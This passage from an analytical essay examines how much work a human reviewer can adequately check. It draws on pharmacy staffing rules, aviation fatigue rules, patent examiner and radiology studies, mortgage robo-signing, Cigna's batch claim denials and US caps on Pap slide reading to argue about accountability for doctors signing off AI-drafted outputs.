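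State pharmacy boards traditionally punished errors and treated staffing as the company's business. Gianutsos describes a Nevada case in which two pharmacists mistakenly gave a pregnant woman misoprostol, a drug that can end a pregnancy, instead of the fertility treatment her doctor had prescribed. The board fined the pharmacists and suspended their licences, and it fined their employer $10,000. The employer's lawyer protested that the only allegation against the company was "that they had these pharmacists". The complaint was self-serving, but it shows how hard it is to hold an employer accountable for working conditions unless a rule makes the employer responsible for them.

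The Ohio Administrative Code's *Minimum standards for the operation of an outpatient pharmacy* requires pharmacies to schedule enough staff to minimise fatigue and distraction, and bars them from basing staffing on prescription volume alone. Since May 2024, it has also required them to give pharmacists sufficient time for each of their professional duties, including dispensing and counselling patients, but it doesn't specify how much time is sufficient.

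Pharmacy staff in Ohio can ask for help in writing. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Requests for additional staff and reports of staffing concerns* requires the pharmacy to reply in writing within 14 business days and to keep the request and the reply for three years. The pharmacy may not dismiss, demote or transfer staff, or withhold a raise, because they asked in good faith. A reply three weeks later doesn't reduce that day's workload, but a state inspector can read the file and see that managers knew about the problem. Texas peer review records, by contrast, are confidential.

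Ohio has a faster remedy that can apply the same day. According to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Outpatient Pharmacy Minimum Standards* (2024), a pharmacy open to the public must either have a short-staffing policy with concrete steps for limiting vaccinations and access points, such as a drive-through window, or leave those decisions to the pharmacist on duty. A pharmacy also may not require anyone to work more than 13 hours in a day, though pharmacists can volunteer to.

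Ohio's ban on quotas applies only to vaccinations, refill reminders and other services outside dispensing. A store may aim for 20 vaccinations a week, for example, but may not require each of its two pharmacists to give ten. The ban doesn't cover a target for prescriptions filled per hour, although the duty to allow sufficient time might. California forbids chain pharmacies to set quotas for any task that requires a pharmacist's or technician's licence, including filling prescriptions. California's rule would be the more useful model for AI sign-off, because a target for approvals per hour directly limits the time for each check.

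Early in 2024, the Ohio board penalised CVS for understaffing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ohio fines 1 CVS store $250K for understaffing* reports that investigators who visited a store in Canton in September 2021 found one pharmacist, one technician and one "care concierge" at work, with ten cars in the drive-through. Seven employees had left at around the same time. The Ohio Capital Journal's *Ohio board fines CVS $250K, places it on indefinite probation* reports that the board fined the company and put the store on probation for at least three years, with sufficient staffing as a condition. Later the same month, CVS agreed to pay another $1.25 million, plus $250,000 for monitoring, and eight more stores went on probation, Cleveland Scene reported. Staff had complained that managers imposed extra, profitable duties while prescriptions fell behind. The board imposed these penalties before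 the detailed rules of May 2024, so a general duty to staff a pharmacy safely can be enough to penalise a company if a regulator is willing to send inspectors.

Since March 2025 Ohio has also limited when its board can discipline a pharmacist for a dispensing error. Under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Disciplinary actions*, the error must have resulted from reckless behaviour, which means disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk "with heedless indifference to the consequences". Pharmacies must also report errors that caused permanent harm, a near-death event or a death, according to a summary in the Register of Ohio (2024).

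Despite this protection, the board can discipline a pharmacist for falling below the prevailing standard of care, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the rule leaves unclear how that fits with the protection for errors. The protection also suits accidental errors, such as misreading a label at the end of a long day, better than deliberate shortcuts. A pharmacist who approves a whole tray of prescriptions without looking has knowingly taken a risk with other people's health, and short staffing may or may not justify that risk. Most doctors who approve AI drafts unread would be in the same position.

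Before 2018, a UK pharmacist who supplied the wrong medicine could commit an offence under the Medicines Act 1968 without being careless. In 2009 a court gave Elizabeth Lee, a locum pharmacist, a suspended prison sentence for a dispensing mistake, which the Court of Appeal later replaced with a £300 fine. A 2018 order created a defence for pharmacy staff who make an inadvertent error while acting in the course of their profession, as long as someone takes reasonable steps to tell the patient promptly once the error comes to light. Parliament extended the defence to hospital pharmacies in 2022. The defence isn't available to anyone who deliberately disregarded patient safety, and it doesn't prevent professional discipline, a civil claim or a charge of gross negligence manslaughter.

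Workload is not formally part of the British defence, which excuses the same slip whether the pharmacy was quiet or busy. This makes it simpler to apply than a defence based on staffing, because nobody has to prove how busy the pharmacy was, but it also gives the employer no new reason to hire more staff.

Other US states give pharmacists more control or have proposed firmer limits. In California, the pharmacist on duty may close a chain pharmacy if they judge the staffing unsafe. But Gianutsos reports that the state's board struggles to enforce its workplace rules because retail pharmacies routinely break them and fail to produce records. Nevada's board has proposed that a pharmacy expecting to fill more than 250 prescriptions a day should generally have two pharmacists on duty for at least 75% of its opening hours between 9 am and 9 pm. Mondaq's *Nevada's Proposed Pharmacy Staffing Rules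 Raise A Broader Question* objects that 275 routine prescriptions in an automated pharmacy may be less work than 200 complicated ones, and that an independent pharmacy in a small town may not find a second pharmacist to hire.

### The aviation rule on fatigue

For US passenger airlines, section 117.5 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes both the airline and the pilot responsible for keeping tired pilots from flying. An airline may not assign a flight duty period to a crew member who has reported for work too tired to fly safely, and the crew member may not accept it. If a pilot reports being too tired to continue, the airline may not let them. Before each flight, every crew member must also affirm that they are fit for duty.

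The airline and the pilot are both responsible, even when the airline ordered the flight and the pilot agreed to it. None of the healthcare rules binds employer and worker so equally. Texas protects a nurse who objects, but lets the nurse work under protest while the committee deliberates. Ohio requires the pharmacy to provide enough staff, but doesn't forbid the pharmacist to work without them.

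The aviation rule has weaknesses too. It depends on tired people noticing and admitting their fatigue, and section 117.5 itself does not ban retaliation. Other sections of the same rules reduce the reliance on self-reporting by setting fixed limits. For instance, a two-pilot crew may fly for no more than eight or nine hours, depending on when they report for duty, and must have had at least ten hours of rest beforehand. An airline can also ground an aircraft, whereas the children's unit in Leicester could not limit its intake.

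Many AI outputs can be delayed, which makes them more like the aircraft than the children's unit. A draft reply about a routine cholesterol result can usually wait until morning, or the doctor can discard it and write two lines instead. A similar rule for sign-off would bar a hospital from assigning, and a doctor from accepting, more approvals than the doctor could adequately check, but someone would first have to work out that number.

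### Should pressure reduce the signer's responsibility?

The case for holding signers responsible even when they have too little time to check is that patients need someone who will refuse to sign unread drafts. Managers can see how long the queue is, but often only the signer knows which drafts went unread. If signers were excused whenever the queue was long, a hospital could get as many approvals as it wanted, with no signer to blame, by making the queue longer, and patients would have the least protection on the busiest days. Patients also can't tell whether the doctor had time to check, so a signature that makes the doctor responsible only when there was time is of little use to them.

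However, the signer doesn't set the staffing. Bawa-Garba did not write the rota or run the computer system, and if she had walked out in protest, the children on the unit would have had one fewer doctor. Refusing is also risky. Gianutsos notes that some pharmacy boards have told pharmacists in public meetings to speak up or quit if conditions are unsafe, and that many fear retaliation because employers could easily replace them. Owners may also feel they have little choice. Bone (2026) reports in *Almost half of pharmacy owners cut staff because of cost pressures* that 47% of community pharmacy contractors in Wales had reduced staffing in the previous 12 months to keep their businesses afloat. Striking off a pharmacist changes none of these conditions, and the replacement would face the same workload.

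Both arguments are right, but about different conduct. It is fair to hold signers responsible for what they can still control under pressure, such as telling someone that the queue is unmanageable, dealing with the most dangerous items first and not claiming to have checked what they haven't. It is much harder to justify punishing them for an error they missed in a queue they had already objected to. Whoever set the staffing level is responsible for that queue, and Ohio's fines against CVS show that a regulator can enforce that responsibility.

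This division of responsibility is fair only if staff can object safely. A nurse in Texas has a form for objecting, a deadline and legal protection from dismissal, but the Federation of State Medical Boards' AI policy gives no comparable way to object to a doctor who has too many AI outputs to check.

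## How many outputs can one reviewer check, and what happens beyond that number?

A rule that limits reviewers to what they can adequately check needs a number, and simple arithmetic supplies it. Suppose that V outputs arrive in a period, one adequate review takes L minutes, and the reviewer has C minutes. Checking everything takes V × L minutes, so the reviewer can check every output properly only if

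V × L ≤ C

Dividing both sides by L gives V ≤ C/L, where C/L is the review capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same condition to patent offices, courts and scientific journals.

A doctor whose eight-hour day leaves 432 usable minutes after breaks and interruptions can check 144 drafts at three minutes each. If 400 drafts arrive every day, checking each day's drafts would take 20 hours. The doctor could leave 256 for the next day, but after five days the backlog would be 1,280 drafts, or almost nine days' work. Otherwise, the doctor could approve 256 drafts unread each day or give all 400 about 65 seconds each.

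The damage from rushing is easy to overlook because, as Naito points out, an institution sees only the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose 5% of the drafts are wrong. With 144 drafts and a detection rate of 80%, the doctor catches about six errors a day and misses one or two. With 400 drafts and a detection rate of 40%, the doctor catches eight and misses 12. A manager who counted only the errors caught would think checking had improved.

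L is the hardest of the three numbers to establish because it varies so much between tasks. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* cites reading times of 35 and 76 seconds for mammograms in the British health service's breast screening. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans of the bowel, radiologists averaged 30.5 minutes on a scan they judged normal. So 65 seconds might be enough for a mammogram but would be far too short for a bowel scan. US law sets a daily limit for people who read Pap slides, but most hospitals that use AI drafts would have to measure L for themselves.

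### Why AI makes the limit easier to exceed

Software can produce more drafts on demand, but a hospital that needs another doctor has to recruit someone with years of training. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), which found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

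Hiring helps for a while. If the doctor's queue starts at 100 drafts a day and grows by 30% a year, it passes the doctor's limit of 144 during the second year. A second doctor would double the limit, but the queue would reach the new limit 2.6 years later. Halving the time per check would add the same 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate would roughly double the time left before the queue reaches the limit. But to stay within the limit permanently, the hospital has to stop the queue growing or expand its review capacity just as fast.

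Naito thinks doctors who use AI for diagnosis may escape this problem, because the hospital controls how many patients they see. That is plausible for scans, since an AI tool doesn't create more patients to scan. It is less plausible for the inbox, where the number of drafts can rise while the number of patients stays the same. Patients can send as many messages as they like, and many clinicians in the Stanford pilot felt prompted to comment on test results more often.

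AI can also increase L. A clumsy sentence in a trainee's note may show where the writer was unsure, but an AI draft can read just as smoothly where it is wrong, so the reviewer has less idea where to look. And if a draft says that a patient "has poor sleep" without giving a source, the reviewer must first work out whether this is a measurement, the patient's own account or the software's inference. Naito expects such uncertainty to add to checking time but notes that nobody has measured by how much.

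Some tools shorten the reviewer's work. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, compares radiologists' reporting times with and without AI. In one study AI cut the time from 170 seconds to 66, in another it made almost no difference, and in a third the time rose from about 4.0 minutes to 4.7. But these are the times radiologists took, which may be less than an adequate check requires. A radiologist who trusts the software too much will also finish sooner.

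Automated tests can do much of the checking when the output is computer code. Legal work is harder to test automatically because a qualified practitioner has to assess it, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The same is true of most of what doctors sign.

### What happens when reviewers get less time

Some of the best evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which sets the number of hours an examiner gets for each application. The hours depend on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion reduces them by roughly 10 to 15%. For inventions in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

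Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners weren't just getting easier cases. As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14 and their time roughly halved, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points, after adjusting for years of experience. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious, a kind of rejection that takes especially long to write. The extra patents appeared to be of lower quality, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

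A patent examiner must grant a patent unless they can give a reason for refusing it, so one who runs out of time tends to approve. Someone reviewing an AI draft is often in the same position, because approving it takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the error and writing something better.

The study assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, so it treats extra grants under time pressure as probable errors instead of measuring mistakes directly. The last two promotions also free examiners from having a colleague review some or all of their decisions, which could make them more lenient regardless of time pressure, although the earlier promotions don't remove any review. In a 2017 comment, Frakes and Wasserman cautioned that it is very difficult to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience, especially at the lower grades.

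Studies of radiologists come closer to measuring errors, but the evidence on speed alone is weak. The study of bowel scans estimated reading times for 4,862 examinations and found that radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal detected more polyps. The difference was small, as 16% more time was associated with a 1% higher detection rate. The slower readers may also have been more careful people who would have found more polyps at any speed.

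Long shifts and heavy workloads are associated with more errors. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an analysis by Hanna and colleagues of 2.9 million examinations, which linked both longer shifts and higher volumes to more major discrepancies in how radiologists interpreted the images. It also describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 8,062 images read by ten residents on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between the residents' first readings and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of the shift. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, another study found that radiologists' errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into the shift.

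This evidence suggests that C depends on how long the reviewer has already been working, as well as on the number of minutes on the rota. A hospital that extends a doctor's shift from eight hours to twelve gets less than 50% more checking, because the doctor checks less well by the end.

Busier staff don't always make more mistakes. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* studied how accurately radiographers, who take the images, gave a first opinion on them. Their average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next, but accuracy didn't change significantly. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, the share of emergency reports that needed correction was slightly lower at night than by day, though the difference could have been due to chance. The night staff wrote about 20 reports an hour, against 26 by day, and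 the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. People with spare capacity can probably absorb extra work without much harm until that capacity runs out.

### Robo-signing

In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to take the home of a borrower who had stopped paying. The lender usually filed an affidavit, a sworn statement of what the borrower owed, signed by an employee who claimed personal knowledge of the facts. Judges routinely decided these cases from the filed documents, without a trial. Foreclosures soared after the US housing market collapsed, and employees began signing affidavits in bulk. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the federal housing department's watchdog, the HUD Office of Inspector General, defines "robosigning" as signing documents automatically without reviewing them or verifying the facts.

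The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC Mortgage. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that his staff brought him 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, the same number as in the doctor's queue. He estimated that an affidavit of the kind at issue took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours, though some of the other documents he signed may have been quicker.

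Stephan compared the sums owed with the company's computer records and looked at the borrower's name, but he didn't read the other paragraphs or check that the exhibits were attached. He relied on the outside lawyers who had drafted the documents to get them right. The ABA Journal reported that his testimony helped to halt foreclosures in 23 states.

Other signers did even less, according to testimony collected by ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom. A OneWest Bank employee spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and trusted a contractor to have vetted it. A Chase employee, asked about her own knowledge of the facts, said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

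At Wells Fargo, some employees admitted to signing as many as 600 documents a day, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Signers told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload. Instead of adding staff, management cut the turnaround time from five to seven days down to one or two. Signers received an email saying that documents would arrive by 9 am for signature by noon and suggesting that they set aside 30 minutes a day. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign, so 30 minutes allowed less than 18 seconds for each.

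One mid-level manager at Wells Fargo tried to find out how many people the job required by starting a two-week study in which she and her staff read and verified each affidavit before signing it. Within days the backlog had grown so large that senior managers noticed and ordered her to go back to signing without reading. In effect, she had measured L and shown that V × L was far greater than C. Her superiors returned L to nearly zero and left V and C unchanged.

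Bank of America's quality control staff testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) counted 809,000 signed documents in the bank's incomplete shipping logs for the two years to September 2010. The ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000.

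In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. The settlement covered other servicing and foreclosure abuses as well as robo-signing, according to HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012). More than $20 billion was to go to relief for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. The servicers also had to ensure that people who signed affidavits had personally reviewed reliable evidence of the default. In a separate criminal case, a judge sentenced a former executive of the contractor Lender Processing Services to five years in prison for her part in a scheme to file more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents, according to the Justice Department.

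The inspectors found that Bank of America and Chase had sworn to debts that were unsupported or miscalculated. The banks maintained that no one had wrongly lost a home, because the borrowers were behind on their payments, and that may well have been true in most cases. But nobody could know which affidavits were wrong without doing the checks the signers had skipped.

### Cigna's PxDx reviews

The robo-signers were overwhelmed by a surge of foreclosures, but the US health insurer Cigna designed a process that left its doctors almost nothing to do except sign. Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Usually, a nurse screened the claim and then a doctor, called a medical director, reviewed it. This could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so paying for a cheap test cost less than denying it.

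Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which relied on a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each illness. Software compared the codes on each claim with the list and flagged claims that didn't match. It followed fixed rules and didn't use a model trained on data. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches. In a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

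Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. A three-minute review of each claim would have taken 15,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, roughly 3,000 every working day.

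Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He said manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. He also argued that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to reject, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care. If the list was good, many of the denials may have been correct. But a list of codes doesn't include what is in a patient's file, which a doctor is supposed to consider in a review.

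Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. A low appeal rate would therefore be a poor measure of how many denials were right.

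Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It added that the reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. In an interview carried by OPB, a public broadcaster, the interviewer relayed Cigna's further claims that automation leaves medical directors more time for complex cases and that a denial shouldn't cost patients extra if they use in-network providers. The reporter replied that the system does approve some claims automatically, but that the investigation concerned the 300,000 it had denied.

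Two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. Cigna had refused to pay for an ultrasound for one and a vitamin D test for the other, according to HealthLeaders, a trade publication. According to The Hospitalist, they mainly alleged that Cigna relied on PxDx instead of giving each claim the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that California requires.

### What a log can and can't prove

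Approvals at Cigna and GMAC carried a person's name. Van Terheyden's letter had a medical director's signature, and Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. At GMAC, notaries kept a log of what they notarised, although Stephan didn't sign in front of them. Anyone checking a single case would have found who was responsible and seen no sign of a problem.

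An approval log records when somebody signed, but not what they read beforehand. Software can stamp a doctor's name and the time on 50 items after one click, so a record could meet the FDA's rule on electronic signatures even if the doctor never reviewed the items.

The same logs reveal much more in bulk. Dividing a signer's working hours by the number of approvals gives the most time they can have spent on each, on average. If that is far below L, they can't have checked everything. A higher average doesn't prove that they did, because a doctor who leaves a draft open for three minutes while taking a phone call produces the same entry as one who reads it. But having no log is worse. Citi didn't track its foreclosure documents during the period under investigation, and the inspectors complained the lack of records hampered their work, according to Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit*.

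A hospital that records the time of every approval could run this calculation on its own AI drafts. A doctor who approved 40 drafts within a minute may have read them all earlier that morning, so the hospital would need to ask. But earlier reading couldn't explain 400 approvals in a day if each draft needs three minutes, because the reading alone would take 20 hours.

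## What happened when the law capped the number of Pap slides one person may read?

US law limits how many Pap slides one person may read in a day. A Pap test looks for early signs of cervical cancer in cells collected from the cervix. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches a slide of these cells under a microscope. If the cytotechnologist finds something abnormal, a supervising pathologist confirms it. If not, the result usually goes out as negative without anyone else looking at the slide. When machines later took over part of the search, regulators had to decide how much a machine-searched slide should count towards the limit.

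### The 1988 law

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal ran a story about "cut-rate Pap mills" whose readers had an "incentive to rush". Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits the story with opening the way to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Ann Moriarty, a pathologist, told Paxton that before the law some laboratories paid readers by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

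Under the CLIA rule in the eCFR, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and reading 100 must take at least eight hours. The limit applies to the person, so a reader with two jobs can't read 100 slides at each. Someone who examines slides for four hours may read at most 50. The laboratory must record how many slides each person examines and the hours spent.

The supervisor must also set a personal limit for each reader, based on that reader's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. Under the rule, 100 slides is an absolute maximum that "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

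Rescreening provides part of the evidence on accuracy. Before results go out, a second qualified person rereads the slides from at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists have judged negative. The laboratory picks these cases at random but must include some patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. If a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality (one more likely to become cancer), the laboratory also rereads her negative slides from the previous five years.

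The personal limits seem to have meant little in practice. Robert Bredt, a laboratory director who also inspected other laboratories, told Paxton that he estimated 95 to 99% of cytotechnologists had their personal limit set at the legal maximum. He had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own readers going too fast. Laboratories checked that the day's total was no more than 100, but they didn't compare it with the hours worked. When inspectors find that someone exceeded a limit, the laboratory has to reread everything that person screened that day.

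Rescreening results also depend on how well the second reader performs. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, points out that the worse the rescreening, the better the original screening appears. Suppose two laboratories each receive 100 abnormal slides and reread every slide they first judged negative. One misses 10 and catches half of them on the second reading, while the other misses 20 and catches a quarter. Both report five errors, but the first sends out five wrong results and the second 15. Gill cites a laboratory that reread 200,000 tests in three months and found no errors made by 33 of its 65 readers.

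According to the FDA's Gutierrez in *Cytology Workload Issues* (2016), the figure of 100 came from expert opinion. Moriarty told Paxton that the number had no scientific backing, though she also thought workload limits were one of the main reasons Pap testing had improved since 1988. She may be right, but the same law also introduced rescreening and closer monitoring of readers, so the effect of the cap is hard to isolate.

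Most laboratories were well below the legal maximum anyway. *Trends in Cervical Cytology Screening and Reporting Practices* (Crothers, Darragh and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of US and other laboratories about their work in 2010. The 531 that gave a speed averaged 8.9 slides an hour, or about 71 in eight hours. One in ten reported 12 or more an hour, which is close to the maximum.

### Counting slides that a machine has already searched

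In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the reader. It chooses them partly by how large the cells' nuclei are, how darkly the nuclei stain and how much of the cell they fill. If all 22 fields look normal, the reader can call the slide negative without searching the rest. If anything looks abnormal, the reader must do a full manual review, which means searching the whole slide. A competing device, FocalPoint GS, which selects ten fields, followed in 2008.

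The FDA at first allowed 200 slides a day on ThinPrep and 170 on FocalPoint. Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, explains that these figures came from the manufacturers' trials. The analysts multiplied readers' hourly rates by eight, with no allowance for breaks. The pathologist Tarik Elsheikh (2012) objected that no reader in either trial had kept up the highest rates for eight hours. The fastest ThinPrep reader, with an average of 230 slides a day, screened for less than five hours a day.

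The limit of 200 was also based on the assumption that few slides would need a full manual review. In the ThinPrep trial, 22% did. If half of a laboratory's slides needed one, a reader who read 200 in a day would search 100 whole slides, already a full day's work under the 1988 law, and look at the selected fields on 100 more.

In 2010 the FDA told laboratories to count slides differently. A slide on which the reader looks only at the selected fields counts as 0.5, a full manual review counts as 1, and a slide that gets both counts as 1.5. If F, M and B are the numbers of each, the day's work must satisfy

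0.5F + M + 1.5B ≤ 100

This is the capacity condition V × L ≤ C with a separate L for each kind of review. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so the limit of 100 slides allows 4.8 minutes for a full manual review. The formula, as Gutierrez sets it out, then allows 2.4 minutes for the fields alone and 7.2 minutes for both kinds of review.

In one of the FDA's examples, a cytotechnologist searches 35 slides without the device, looks only at the selected fields on 60, and does both on 20. These count as 35 + 30 + 30 = 95 slides, which is within the limit, although the person has handled 115. At the formula's rates, the work would take 456 minutes and leave 24 minutes of an eight-hour day for everything else.

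Faison calculated from the trial data that reviewing the fields alone took about 1.35 minutes and both reviews together about 6.15. Those times would have justified weights of roughly 0.3 and 1.3, but the FDA rounded them up to 0.5 and 1.5 as a "simpler and safer" approach. The change tightened the limit substantially. If 22% of slides need a full manual review, the formula allows about 139 slides a day instead of 200. A reader can reach 200 only if no slide needs a full manual review.

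Even so, 2.4 minutes may be too little. Renshaw, Underwood and colleagues (2016), in *Time consumed by microscopic and nonmicroscopic tasks in image-assisted gynecologic screening*, timed 11 cytotechnologists on 550 slides. Slides that needed review of only the selected fields took three minutes on average, about 60% of it spent on tasks away from the microscope. At that speed, 200 slides would take ten hours. Slides that needed both reviews took 5.6 minutes, well under the 7.2 allowed.

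The formula therefore gives too little time for the easy slides and more than enough for the hard ones. It also gives a hurried reader a reason to avoid full manual reviews, since ordering one triples how much the slide counts towards the limit.

Gutierrez proposed replacing the fixed weights with ones the device would calculate from each reader's recent work. That would suit a reader who is naturally quick and accurate. But if the weights depended mainly on speed, readers who rushed would be allowed to read more slides, so the method would need a minimum time per slide. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range taken from a timing study of 102 readers.

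### Three readers who sped up

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) describes the best-known test of these limits, at PA Labs in Indianapolis. The study followed three cytotechnologists, with between 2.5 and 18.5 years of experience, through 9,667 slides over eight weeks. The laboratory relieved them of all other duties. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. In the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them to try to read about 15% more slides than in the second phase, but told them that this was not a quota. Colleagues outside the study reread every slide.

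| Measure | Usual pace | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Slides called atypical, a mild abnormality | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Slides called high-grade | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Abnormal slides missed at first reading | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The readers found fewer abnormalities overall, mostly because they found fewer atypical cells, the mildest category. Elsheikh and colleagues report that both decreases are unlikely to be due to chance. But the decrease in high-grade findings and the increase in missed slides were too small, given the number of slides, to rule out chance.

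The paper also gives two different counts of abnormal slides for the final phase, 267 in one table and 300 in another, out of 3,107 slides read. The rate is 8.6% using the first count and 9.7% using the second, so the fall from 10.4% may have been smaller than reported.

Other evidence suggests that the readers became less careful. Among the slides they called atypical, the share that tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, probably because they still flagged the more obvious cases but let doubtful ones pass. In interviews afterwards, they said that they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full manual review. Two had used a timer to keep pace. They had stopped showing difficult slides to colleagues because it took too long, and sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two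 slides earlier. All three said that they couldn't work at that speed routinely.

They had also set themselves quotas, although the researchers had told them there were none. A ban on using the maximum as a target may therefore do little good if staff know that their managers want more slides read. Elsheikh notes that instead of quotas, some laboratories set personal "expectations," which are not usually considered illegal.

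Under the 2010 formula, the readers' usual pace counts as about 66 slides a day and their final pace as about 83. Their accuracy seems to have fallen while they were still under the legal limit of 100.

The study had only three readers, no comparison group that kept to its usual pace, and little time for anyone to adapt. The readers also knew that someone else would check every slide, which may have made them less cautious. A second study, by Levi and colleagues, used the same design with three other readers and the FocalPoint device. As Elsheikh describes it, their workload rose from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day, and the share of slides they called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. Six readers are still very few, but similar results in two laboratories with different devices are less likely to be due to chance.

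### The profession's advice

In 2011, the American Society of Cytopathology, a professional body for specialists in diagnosing disease from cells, recommended a limit below the legal one. It advised that a laboratory's readers should average no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the 2010 formula (Elsheikh, Austin and colleagues, 2013, *American society of cytopathology workload recommendations for automated pap test screening*). It also advised that nobody should screen Pap tests for more than seven hours a day, and that an eight-hour shift should include a lunch break and two shorter paid breaks.

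The society also recommended that readers manually search the whole slide for at least 15% of imaged slides, or for twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. A laboratory that finds abnormalities in 10% of its slides would need to search at least 20% of its imaged slides in full. This minimum protects full searches, which the PA Labs readers cut when they hurried and which the formula discourages.

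Elsheikh (2015) gives the example of a reader who handles 100 slides and searches 20 of them in full. The other 80 count as 40 and the 20 count as 30, which makes exactly 70. At the minimum full-search rate of 15%, a reader could handle at most about 107 slides. But the 70 is an average for the laboratory, so a fast and accurate reader could do more if others did less.

In a 2012 presentation to a federal advisory committee, Elsheikh showed that reading the legal maximum of 200 slides a day allows 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide takes about 48 seconds and using the computer takes another 43, which leaves 53 seconds to look at the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each.

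Several other professional societies endorsed the advice. Birdsong (2012), speaking to the same committee for a group of them, asked for a system that would let regulators change the limits as better evidence appeared. Roberson (2012), speaking for the cytotechnologists' society, pointed out that the 1988 limit predated automated screening and much of the data entry now involved, and asked for flexibility. The federal maximum is still 100 slides.

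### Genius and the limit of 200

A newer device, Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, uses a neural network to search a digital image of the whole slide. It shows the reader a gallery of 30 images of cells or clusters, with more available on request. The reader must go through the whole gallery and can zoom in on any part of the slide. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, the reader must examine the glass slide under a microscope.

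Under FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a case read on Genius counts as 0.5 slides, or 1.5 if the reader also searches the glass slide in full. One person may therefore read up to 200 cases a day if none needs a full search. On the older devices, an abnormal-looking field always required a full manual review, so the case counted as 1.5. A Genius reader can study an abnormal case on the screen and still count it as 0.5. The nominal maximum is the same as under the 2010 formula, but readers are much more likely to be able to reach it.

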